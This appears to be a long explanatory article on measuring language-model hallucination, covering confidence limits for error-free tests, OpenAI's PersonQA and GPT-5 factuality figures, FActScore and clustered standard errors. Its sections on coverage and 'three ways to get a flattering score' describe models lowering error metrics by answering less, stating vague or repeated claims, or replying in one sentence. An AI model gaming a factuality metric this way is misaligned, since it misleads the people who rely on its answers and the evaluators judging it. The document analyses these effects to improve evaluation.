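| True error rate | 20 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions |
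|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 1.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If 30 models all have a true error rate of 5%, about 11 of them should answer 20 questions without a mistake. The other 19 or so will make at least one error, so a table of results will appear to show two groups of models even though all 30 have the same error rate. Giving every model the same questions doesn't change the expected number of perfect scores, but it makes them more likely to occur together, because an easy set of questions raises all the models' scores.

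The upper limit has to rise to allow for this. With 30 models, a simple and cautious correction divides the 5% by 30, which keeps the chance that any of the limits is too low at or below 5%. The limit for a model that makes no errors on 20 questions then rises from 14% to 27%.

Selection affects large tests too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models. The two leading models tied at 79.2%, and the researchers estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The test could not reliably rank the 13 models in the leading group.

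In their analysis, the inflation of the top score among closely matched models shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. By that rule, a 20-question test would inflate the top score about five times as much as a 500-question test. Error-free models in a short test are an extreme case, because many share first place and none can score higher. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends giving confidence intervals for the ranks themselves, which would at least make such ties visible.

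The simplest remedy is to test the successful models again on new questions. Xu and colleagues did something similar to check their correction. They ranked models on half of the tasks in each benchmark and scored them on the other half. On average, the leader's score in the half used for ranking was off by 2.4 points. In a retest of 20 questions, a model with a 5% error rate has only a 36% chance of a second perfect score. The tester should calculate the new limit from the retest alone, because the models were selected by their scores on the first set of questions.

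### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the questions as a random draw from some larger population, and the limit applies only to that population. A tester may care only about the fixed set of questions. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on a broader population of similar questions "generalised accuracy". If a model makes no errors on the fixed set, its error rate on that set is zero, apart from variation between runs. The uncertainty arises when someone uses the result to describe other questions.

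Twenty questions about Nobel laureates can put an upper limit on a model's error rate for Nobel laureates, but not for local councillors. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), a study of chatbots that claim abilities they do not have, shows how badly a limit from one domain can fail in others. In 100 sessions in one domain, the GPT and Grok models made no such claims, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 3.7%. In scenarios from six other domains, they made such claims in an average of 44% and 77% of sessions, respectively.

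The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, meaning that a correct answer to one doesn't make a correct answer to another more likely. Five questions about the same person violate this assumption, because a model that gets someone's birthplace right will probably get their profession right too. Claims from a single biography have the same problem.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing several school mathematics problems from the same template affects test scores. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation (how much it varied from draw to draw) of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

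The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions from each source and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different sources) to 1 (identical). Suppose a tester asks five questions about each of ten people and gets 50 correct answers. If ρ is 0.04, about the value Qiu found for programming tasks from the same repository, the upper limit on the error rate rises only from 5.8% to about 6.7%. If ρ is 0.74, the value for the mathematics templates, the 50 questions count as about 13 independent ones and the limit is roughly 21%. The tester can't estimate ρ from the test itself, because 50 correct answers contain no variation to measure. Qiu solves this by taking ρ from earlier results on similar questions.

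Finally, the tester has to fix the number of questions in advance and report the result whatever it is. A model with a 10% error rate has a 12% chance of a perfect score on one 20-question test, but a 32% chance of at least one perfect score if it takes three. If the tester publishes only the perfect score, the 14% upper limit calculated from it is too low.

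## OpenAI's PersonQA and the effect of answering less

Asking more questions reduces the role of luck in a score, but a model can still lower its overall error rate by leaving questions unanswered. Scores on PersonQA, OpenAI's in-house test of facts about people, show how large this effect can be. OpenAI reported them in several system cards, the testing and safety documents it publishes with new models.

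OpenAI (2025), in its system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, describes PersonQA as "a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people". OpenAI's *deep research system card* adds that the facts fall into 18 categories. Each model gets two scores: accuracy, which is how often it answered correctly, and hallucination rate, which is how often it hallucinated. In April 2025 OpenAI published these figures, along with results on the public SimpleQA test:

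| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA accuracy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

All three are reasoning models, and they answered closed-book. The newer o3 had about twice o1's hallucination rate on PersonQA, but it also got more questions right.

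### The missing share

The two PersonQA scores, accuracy and hallucination rate, don't add up to 1. They leave 37% of the questions unaccounted for with o1 and 8% with o3. OpenAI does not define this remainder, but presumably these are questions the model didn't answer. If so, the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model got wrong, and o1's error rate on the questions it answered is 0.16 / (0.47 + 0.16), or 25%.

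The same calculation works for the other models that OpenAI tested without search. The December 2024 scores come from the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), those for GPT-4.5 from its own card (OpenAI, 2025), and those for o3-mini from the deep research card.

| Model | Card | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | o1 | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
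| o1-mini | o1 | 20% | 27% | 53% | 57% |
| o1, December 2024 | o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o3-mini | deep research | 22% | 15% | 63% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o1, April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | o3 and o4-mini | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

GPT-4o's scores differ between system cards. The o1 and deep research cards both give 50% correct and 30% wrong, while the GPT-4.5 card gives 28% and 52%. Those are exactly GPT-4o mini's scores in the o1 card, so someone probably copied the wrong column. OpenAI says it used the latest public version of GPT-4o, so the model may have become worse, but it would be unlikely to match both of GPT-4o mini's scores by chance. The higher error rate makes GPT-4.5 look like a much bigger improvement, because its 19% error rate is 63% below 52% but only 37%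 below 30%.

OpenAI also says that PersonQA measures a model's "accuracy on attempted answers", which fits the table poorly. If both scores covered only attempted answers, they would add up to 1, but o1's add up to 0.63. If accuracy covered only attempted answers and the hallucination rate covered all questions, o1's 47% accuracy would mean that 53% of its attempts were wrong. Its 16% hallucination rate would then mean that it attempted just 30% of the questions.

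That is arithmetically possible, but the same reading gives an odd result for models with web search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.966 and a hallucination rate of 0.024 for o3 with search. On this reading, o3 would have left about 29% of the questions unanswered even though it could look them up. If both scores are shares of all questions, o3 left 1% unanswered, which is far more plausible.

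The unanswered share may include refusals as well as abstentions. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private information such as home addresses, and a model might wrongly apply that rule to a public fact. So o1's 37% doesn't necessarily measure how often it recognised the limits of its knowledge.

### Fewer errors and fewer answers

o3-mini has the lowest overall error rate in the table, 15%. But it got only 22% of the questions right, and two in five of the answers it gave were wrong. GPT-4.5 got slightly more questions wrong, 19%, but answered more than three times as many correctly.

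Both o1-mini and o4-mini were wrong in 57% of their answers, but o4-mini answered 84% of the questions and o1-mini only 47%. As a share of all questions, the hallucination rate was therefore 48% for o4-mini and 27% for o1-mini. This gap comes almost entirely from how many questions each model answered, although the hallucination rate alone would make it look as if OpenAI's small reasoning models had become much less reliable.

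The ranking of o1 and GPT-4.5 depends on which version of o1 is compared. In the GPT-4.5 card, o1's overall error rate is 20% and GPT-4.5's is 19%, practically a tie. By April, o1's rate had fallen to 16%. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for live models come from their latest versions and may differ from those at launch.

The later o1 therefore has a lower overall error rate than GPT-4.5 (16% against 19%) but a higher error rate when it answers (25% against 20%). Per 100 questions, GPT-4.5 gives 31 more right answers and three more wrong ones. The later o1 would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than ten times the reward for a right one.

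o1's own error rate also fell mostly because its coverage fell, from 75% to 63%. If o1 had been wrong as often when it answered as it was in December, the lower coverage alone would have cut its overall error rate from 20% to 17%. The update removed eight right answers per 100 questions along with four wrong ones, which is a poor trade unless errors are very harmful. OpenAI may also have changed the questions or the grading between the two cards, which would explain part of the difference.

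### Whether o3 hallucinates more

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, noted that the April scores had prompted dozens of headlines about a sharp rise in hallucination, and doubted that the result was interesting enough to justify them. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones, but it said the cause needed more research.

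The table supports OpenAI's explanation in part. Per 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 had answered 92% of the questions with o1's error rate of 25% per answer, it would have been wrong on about 23% of all questions instead of 33%. Answering more questions therefore accounts for about seven of the 17 extra errors. The other ten occurred because o3's answers were wrong more often.

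Even that doesn't show that o3 was worse at the questions both models answered, because the questions o1 left unanswered were presumably harder than the rest. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions that o1 answered, it would have got 12 of the other 29 right, or 41%, which is respectable for questions that o1 did not answer. o3 could equally have done worse on the shared questions and better on the others. OpenAI would have to publish the results question by question to settle this.

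The SimpleQA scores suggest that coverage is a large part of the cause. On that test, o1 already answered 91% of the questions, so o3 could add few answers even though it answered practically all of them. Its hallucination rate was only seven points higher than o1's, compared with 17 points higher on PersonQA.

For someone who relies on the answers, o3's extra errors are a drawback whatever their cause. The net score, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, is 31% for o1 and 26% for o3. The two models would tie if a wrong answer had about 0.7 times the weight of a right one, so o3 is the better choice only for people who give errors less weight than that, perhaps because they check every answer anyway.

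The headlines were more justified for o4-mini, which gave fewer right answers than o1 and three times as many wrong ones. It therefore ranks below o1 however heavily errors are penalized. OpenAI says this is expected, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

The table shows that o3 was wrong about people much more often than o1, partly because it answered questions that o1 had left unanswered. It does not support the broader claim that newer models hallucinate more, which is wrong for this set of models. GPT-4.5 came out two months before o3 and had the highest accuracy and the lowest error rate when answering. The error rate when answering was about the same for o3 (36%) as for the older GPT-4o (38%).

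### What outsiders cannot check

Willison pointed out that OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. The cards include neither the questions nor the number of questions, so nobody outside the company can put a confidence interval on the scores or tell whether the three-point gap between o1 and GPT-4.5 is due to chance.

The three-decimal scores from July 2025 hint at the size of the test. The card lists 0.966 and 0.024 for o3 with search, and 0.943 and 0.043 for ChatGPT agent, which can also operate a web browser. If each score is a whole number of questions divided by the same total, PersonQA had at least 493 questions by then, so it was not a short test. This inference fails if OpenAI averaged several runs, and the earlier cards may have used a different set of questions.

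Outsiders also don't know whom the questions are about. Models tend to make more errors about obscure people, so a hallucination rate of 33% would be alarming for questions about heads of state but fairly ordinary for questions about minor academics. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI told the models they could say "I don't know" either, and that instruction could easily change how many questions o1 left unanswered.

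Differences in settings can affect scores even when the questions are public. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o4-mini got 20% of SimpleQA right and 79% wrong, but in its later comparison with gpt-5-thinking-mini the same model got 24% right and 75% wrong. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so a four-point change is too large to be luck. The model version, the instructions or the grading must have differed. A change of that size would reverse the order of o1 and GPT-4.5 on PersonQA's overall error rate.

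Keeping PersonQA's questions unpublished makes them less likely to end up in training data, but it also prevents other developers from running the test on their own models. PersonQA therefore can't show whether OpenAI's models hallucinate more or less than other developers' models.

### Search and outdated answers

Deep research, a system that browses the web and writes reports, runs on an early version of o3. It got 86% of PersonQA questions right and 13% wrong. OpenAI found that the 13% was too high because some of the reference answers were out of date. For example, the system might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the reference answer did, and the grader would count that as a hallucination.

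This problem could affect closed-book models too. A model with recent training data may lose the point for including the youngest child, while an older model gains it by giving the outdated number. OpenAI does not estimate how many questions were affected, but says future versions of the test will need more careful checks of the answers.

Five months after the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI reported an overall error rate of 2.4% for o3 with search, against 33% without it. ChatGPT agent, which always has web access, had an error rate of 4.3%. Search appears to remove more than 90% of o3's errors on PersonQA. OpenAI does not say whether it had corrected the reference answers by then, so corrections may account for some of the improvement over deep research's 13%.

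Wrong reference answers matter more at these low error rates. If a few per cent of a test's reference answers are wrong, it can't rank models that make errors at a similar rate. On SimpleQA, ChatGPT agent scored below o3 with search, and OpenAI found that the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading, including cases where Wikipedia may be wrong. Such flaws could also explain the gap of about two points between the two models on PersonQA.

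### Conversations flagged by users

The only hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI, lists the same test. OpenAI measures how often a model's new response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged.

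GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning. OpenAI warns that the conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave it a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, and later changed them back. Astra's rate was about 66% lower than Sol's in the original figures and about 79% lower in the changed ones. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, setup and run. A few percentage points is a large variation for a rate of 4.2%.

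Forlini does not say which test produced these rates. They probably come from the flagged conversations, since the card has no other hallucination test, but they could count any factual error or only repeats of the flagged one. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to her that the card gives barely any details of the test, not even the number of items. OpenAI gave similarly few details about PersonQA.

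For other models, OpenAI has published only relative improvements. The Verge reported in May 2026, in an article reposted by techyes, that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. In August, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported results on a separate set of prompts about finance, medicine and law. The share of responses with at least one factual error was about 68% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62% lower for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna than for GPT-5.5 Instant. Without the underlying rates, readers can't tell whether a 62% fall was from 50% to 19% or from 5% to 1.9%.

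The August update also made GPT-5.6 Sol's answers more concise, so some of the 68% may come from saying less. This is the coverage effect within a single response rather than across a set of questions.

The selection of conversations also favours new models. Users flagged them because an earlier model had made a mistake, and some of those mistakes happened by chance and would not recur on a second attempt. A new model with the same underlying error rate would therefore do better on these conversations than the original model did. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models whose errors users flagged, its comparison with GPT-6 Astra is biased towards GPT-6 Astra.

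Flagged conversations have the advantage of coming from real use, which rarely resembles a set of 500 short questions about public figures. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains few of the biographical errors that PersonQA was built to find. The PersonQA tables also included accuracy alongside the hallucination rate, but neither measure on the flagged conversations counts correct information, so a model could improve on both measures by leaving more out.

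## Biographies split into single claims: FActScore

Each PersonQA question covers one fact. Calculating a hallucination rate for a whole biography requires counting the true claims as well as the false ones, which Monperrus did not do. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counts both by splitting a biography into atomic claims and calculating the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

### How the score works

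1. The tester chooses people who have a Wikipedia page and sends the model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" with each name.
2. The tester sets aside any reply in which the model abstains.
3. A person or a language model splits each remaining biography into atomic claims.
4. A person or a language model checks every claim against Wikipedia.
5. The tester calculates the supported share for each biography and averages these shares.

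If the model writes biographies of *R* people, and *f* is the supported share in one biography, then

f = supported claims / all claims

FActScore = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_R) / R

FActScore gives each person equal weight, however long the biography. Suppose a model makes 10 claims about one person, all supported by Wikipedia, and 40 about another, half of them supported. The model's FActScore is 75%, the average of 100% and 50%, although Wikipedia supports only 30 of the 50 claims, or 60%.

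Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims.

The method assumes that nobody can dispute whether Wikipedia supports a claim, that Wikipedia does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. The last assumption is the hardest to accept for biographies. In ChatGPT's answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the invented murders would count as a few unsupported claims, each with the same weight as his correct home town or number of children.

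FActScore excludes abstentions, so it resembles 100% minus the error rate when answering. A model that writes only about very famous people can score well, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

The code that Min (2023) published also includes a length penalty. If a biography has *n* claims and *n* is 10 or less, the code multiplies its score by

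exp(1 − 10/n)

The multiplier is 1 for ten claims, 0.37 for five and 0.02 for two. Users can switch the penalty off.

Automatic detection of abstentions is off by default, and the general-purpose detector is crude. It discards any reply that starts with "I'm sorry" or contains the words "provide more". It would miss an abstention such as "I don't have reliable information about her" and wrongly discard a biography of a politician who promised to provide more housing. Min advises users to write a detector for their own model.

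### A biography of six claims

Suppose a model writes this about an invented linguist: "Vera Aske is a Norwegian linguist, born in 1951. She wrote a grammar of Northern Sami. Her publisher withdrew one of her books. She left the University of Oslo."

| Claim | Wikipedia | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aske is Norwegian | Agrees | Supported |
| Aske is a linguist | Agrees | Supported |
| Aske was born in 1951 | Gives 1953 | Unsupported |
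| Aske wrote a grammar of Northern Sami | Does not mention it | Unsupported |
| Aske's publisher withdrew one of her books | Agrees | Supported |
| Aske left the University of Oslo | Agrees | Supported |

The score is 4/6, or 67%. The length penalty multiplies it by 0.51, which leaves 34%. If the model also writes 30 claims about a second person, 15 of them supported, and abstains on a third, its FActScore without the penalty is the average of 67% and 50%, or 58%, because the person it abstained on is left out of the average.

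### The scores from 2023

Min and colleagues chose 183 people evenly from 20 groups, defined by fame and nationality. They tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, the last of which searched the web, and paid freelance fact-checkers to mark the biographies these systems wrote.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it wrote about | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
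| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Unsupported claims | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant claims | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

The last two rows are recalculated from the published shares to exclude abstentions. A claim was irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the person, or if it only elaborated on an unsupported claim, such as by describing a TV show the person never appeared in. Irrelevant claims lowered the score just as unsupported ones did, so subtracting a FActScore from 100% overstates the hallucination rate. For Perplexity, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person, this more than doubles the rate, from 12% to 28.5%.

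ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. Perplexity's score also fell, by half, even though it uses search. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography, and Zhao and colleagues later found the same pattern with GPT-4o.

Marking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it and tested 12 models on another 500 people. With ChatGPT as the judge, GPT-4 scored 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%. But GPT-4 abstained slightly less often and made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. For every 100 people, GPT-4 made roughly 3,900 supported claims and 1,400 unsupported ones, while ChatGPT made roughly 2,200 and 900. GPT-4 therefore gave readers much more correct information and many more errors, which the nearly equal scores don't show.

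### GPT-5 on the same prompts

OpenAI reused FActScore's prompts for GPT-5 but graded the replies differently. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model first listed the relevant claims in each reply, counting repeated claims once. Other copies of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, ran up to three web searches per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

The error rates come from two charts in the card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

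| Model | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | not shown |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not shown |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

OpenAI says that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3, and the charts show this both with and without browsing. But o3 does poorly on this test. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking is only about a third lower than that of the older GPT-4o, and gpt-5-main, which OpenAI presents as GPT-4o's successor, did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

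The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is odd because their error rates on the PersonQA questions they answered were almost the same (38% and 36%). A likely reason is that a model writing a biography chooses which claims to make. GPT-4o may have kept to well-known facts while o3 added details, whereas PersonQA tested both models on the same facts. The charts for these prompts don't show the number of claims or abstentions, so outsiders can't check this.

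OpenAI did publish claim counts for a separate test on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. In that test, gpt-5-main got 9.6% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8). gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3, and made 7.2 correct claims per response against o3's 7.7, so saying less can explain little of that improvement.

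These rates can't be compared with the 2023 scores. ChatGPT's score of 58.3% meant that 41.7% of its claims were unsupported or irrelevant, but OpenAI checked claims against the whole web and excluded irrelevant ones. OpenAI's grader also makes mistakes. It agreed with human markers on 75% of claims from the ChatGPT-style prompts, and OpenAI found that it was usually right when they disagreed. Even so, wrongly rejecting 2% of true claims would by itself produce twice the error rate that gpt-5-thinking had with browsing.

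For GPT-5.2, OpenAI again reported error rates on ChatGPT-style prompts and found that the model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better.

### Three ways to get a flattering score

The biography of Vera Aske would score 100% if the model replaced its two unsupported claims with "She was born in the twentieth century" and "She has published on language", but the reader would learn less. Repeating true claims also raises the score, because each repetition counts as another supported claim. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily scored over 80%.

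Their remedy is a filter that runs before the fact-checking. It starts from statements that are true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "she is a person" or "she is famous", and estimates how probable each claim is given those statements. The weight of a claim is

−log P(claim | obvious statements)

so a claim that is nearly certain has a weight close to zero, and a surprising one has a high weight. The filter then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. "She is a linguist" would stay and "She studies language" would go.

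True claims can also be off the subject. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five training methods meant to make models more accurate, applying each to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It used FActScore's prompts with VeriScore, a newer checker that searches the web. Depending on the method, 36% to 46% of the full-length biographies contained true claims that did not answer the prompt. Removing these claims lowered the share of claims counted as supported by 4 to 7 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, since human markers agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

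The model could also have stopped after "Vera Aske is a Norwegian linguist", which makes two claims and scores 100%. The length penalty would cut that to 2%, but it has no effect beyond ten claims, so eleven safe claims can score as well as sixty. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, one of the five methods taught the model to reply in about one sentence, with 0.6 claims on average. That method had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model.

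They therefore also reported F1, the measure Monperrus used for his judges. Precision here is the supported share, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target, 20 for biographies, capped at 100%. The two-claim text about Aske has a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%, so its F1 is 18%. The six-claim text has a precision of 67% and a recall of 20%, which gives an F1 of 31%, so it scores higher despite its errors. The target is somewhat arbitrary, and changing it moved F1 by more than 10 points for identical replies.

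The last two claims about Aske raise a subtler problem, because together they can mislead even if each is true. Anyone who reads that her publisher withdrew a book and that she left the university will assume that she lost her job because of the scandal. If she had left ten years earlier for a better post, both claims would still count as correct, because Wikipedia supports them.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this weakness with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They split each summary into events, shuffled them, and had GPT-4o mini write a fluent story in the new order. FActScore was no better than chance at scoring the correct summary above the shuffled one. GPT-4o mini did better when it judged the whole text at once, but still ranked the pair correctly only about 64% of the time. Their proposed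 score, which also checks the order of events, beat earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. Biographies may be less vulnerable than fiction because they usually give dates.

### Mistakes in the checking

A false biography that mixes facts about two people with the same name can get a perfect FActScore. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. A Llama model wrote about a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936, like the swimmer, and died in 1970, like the football figure. Every claim matched one of the two men's Wikipedia pages, so the FActScore was 100%.

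Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names and gave five models Wikipedia passages to work from. Their corrected score, D-FActScore, groups the claims a reader would take to be about one person, finds the best-fitting Wikipedia page, and checks the group against that page alone. When people did the scoring, biographies from two open models scored 8% to 16% lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore. ChatGPT mixed people up much less often.

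Gaps in Wikipedia have the opposite effect. Aske's grammar, for example, may well exist. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about obscure people and found that three were true. With so few claims, the 95% Wilson interval around that 10% runs from about 3% to 26%.

Amatya and colleagues found a much larger problem when they checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of a web search. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, and the ranking of the methods changed. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. The published FActScore code also uses a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023 unless the user supplies another, so newer facts can count as errors, as they did on PersonQA.

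Automatic judges add errors of their own. Min and colleagues say that their automatic version comes within 2 points of the human score, but no single judge did so for all three systems:

| Judge, with access to Wikipedia | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B with a second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

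Getting the error down to 2 points requires a different judge for Perplexity than for the other two systems, and someone testing a new model can't know which judge to use without human marking. The LLaMA judge was worse than ChatGPT at individual claims, but its average was closer to the human score for two of the systems because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected. Both judges ranked the three systems correctly.

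More recent checkers still reject too many claims. Two researchers on Amatya's team labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a hallucination rate based on its rejections would be too high. Splitting the text into claims is also inconsistent, and two runs produced identical lists for fewer than half of the replies. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, at least lets testers use the same software across studies.

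### Why 600 claims are not 600 tests

Even a few biographies produce many claims, but errors about the same person tend to occur together, so the results look more certain than they are. If a model confuses Vera Aske with a Danish painter of the same name, it will probably get her nationality, profession, birth year and works wrong. In a test with 20 people and 30 claims about each, this mix-up could raise the error rate from 0% to 5%. Fame has a similar effect, because most claims about a head of state will be right and many about a minor academic will be wrong.

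Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups like this. The standard error measures how much a score would vary if the tester drew new questions. Let *s* be 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, let s̄ be the average over all *n* claims, and let SE be the usual standard error. Then

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

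where the sum covers every ordered pair of different claims, *i* and *j*, from the same biography. If claims in a biography tend to be right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

Miller calculated both the usual and the clustered standard error for Anthropic models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual one was 0.44 points and the clustered one 1.34, about three times as large. He advises testers to publish the number of groups as well as the number of questions. In a biography test, each person is a group. The software library *evalci* (2026) does the calculation automatically.

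If a test finds no errors, every *s* equals the average and Miller's formula gives zero, just as the usual one does. The tester then has to divide the number of claims by the correction from the section on zero errors, called the design effect. For *m* claims per biography with a correlation of ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula follows from adding up variances. If each claim has variance *v*, the total for *m* independent claims has variance *mv*. If the claims are correlated, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ*v*, so the variance of the total is *mv*(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

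For 20 biographies with 30 claims each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 600 claims are equivalent to about 62 independent ones. If all 600 are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.7%, rather than the 0.5% it would be for 600 independent claims.

The correlation of 0.3 is assumed, but it is not an extreme value. Miller's figures include a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, where the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.28. Claims within a biography could be more or less correlated than translations of a problem.

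With the same 600 claims and the same correlation, more people and shorter biographies give a much tighter limit:

| People | Claims about each | Worth in independent claims | Upper limit after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 62 | 4.7% |
| 60 | 10 | 162 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 6 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.5% |

Longer biographies barely help. Twenty biographies can never be worth more than 20/0.3, or about 67 independent claims, even if each contains thousands.

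The same correction applies to GPT-5's results. OpenAI does not say how many people its test covered. Suppose it used the original 183, with 30 claims about each. If all 5,490 claims were independent, the 1.9-point difference between GPT-4o's 5.6% and gpt-5-thinking's 3.7% would have a margin of error of 0.8 points, so it would be too large to be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows to about 2.5 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The gap of more than 20 points between o3 and gpt-5-thinking would far exceed the margin either way.

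## Obscure and invented people: when models decline to answer

A FActScore covers only the people a model wrote about. To find out when models decline, testers ask about obscure people, for whom declining is often right, and invented people, for whom it is always right. Most of these tests count abstentions and refusals together.

### Random entries from a knowledge graph

*KGHaluBench* takes its questions from Wikidata, a public database with about 118 million entries. Wikidata is a knowledge graph, which means that it stores facts as links between entries. One link, labelled "place of birth", runs from Robin Williams to Chicago. A program builds each question in three steps:

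1. It picks an entry at random, giving priority to rarer types such as paintings.
2. It picks three of the entry's links at random, leaving out trivial ones such as a person's given name.
3. It asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes those three facts.

In the published example, the model must describe Robin Williams and give his occupation, birthplace and children. The question includes his years of birth and death, which helps rule out namesakes. The instructions also require the model to state that it can't answer if it doesn't know the subject well enough.

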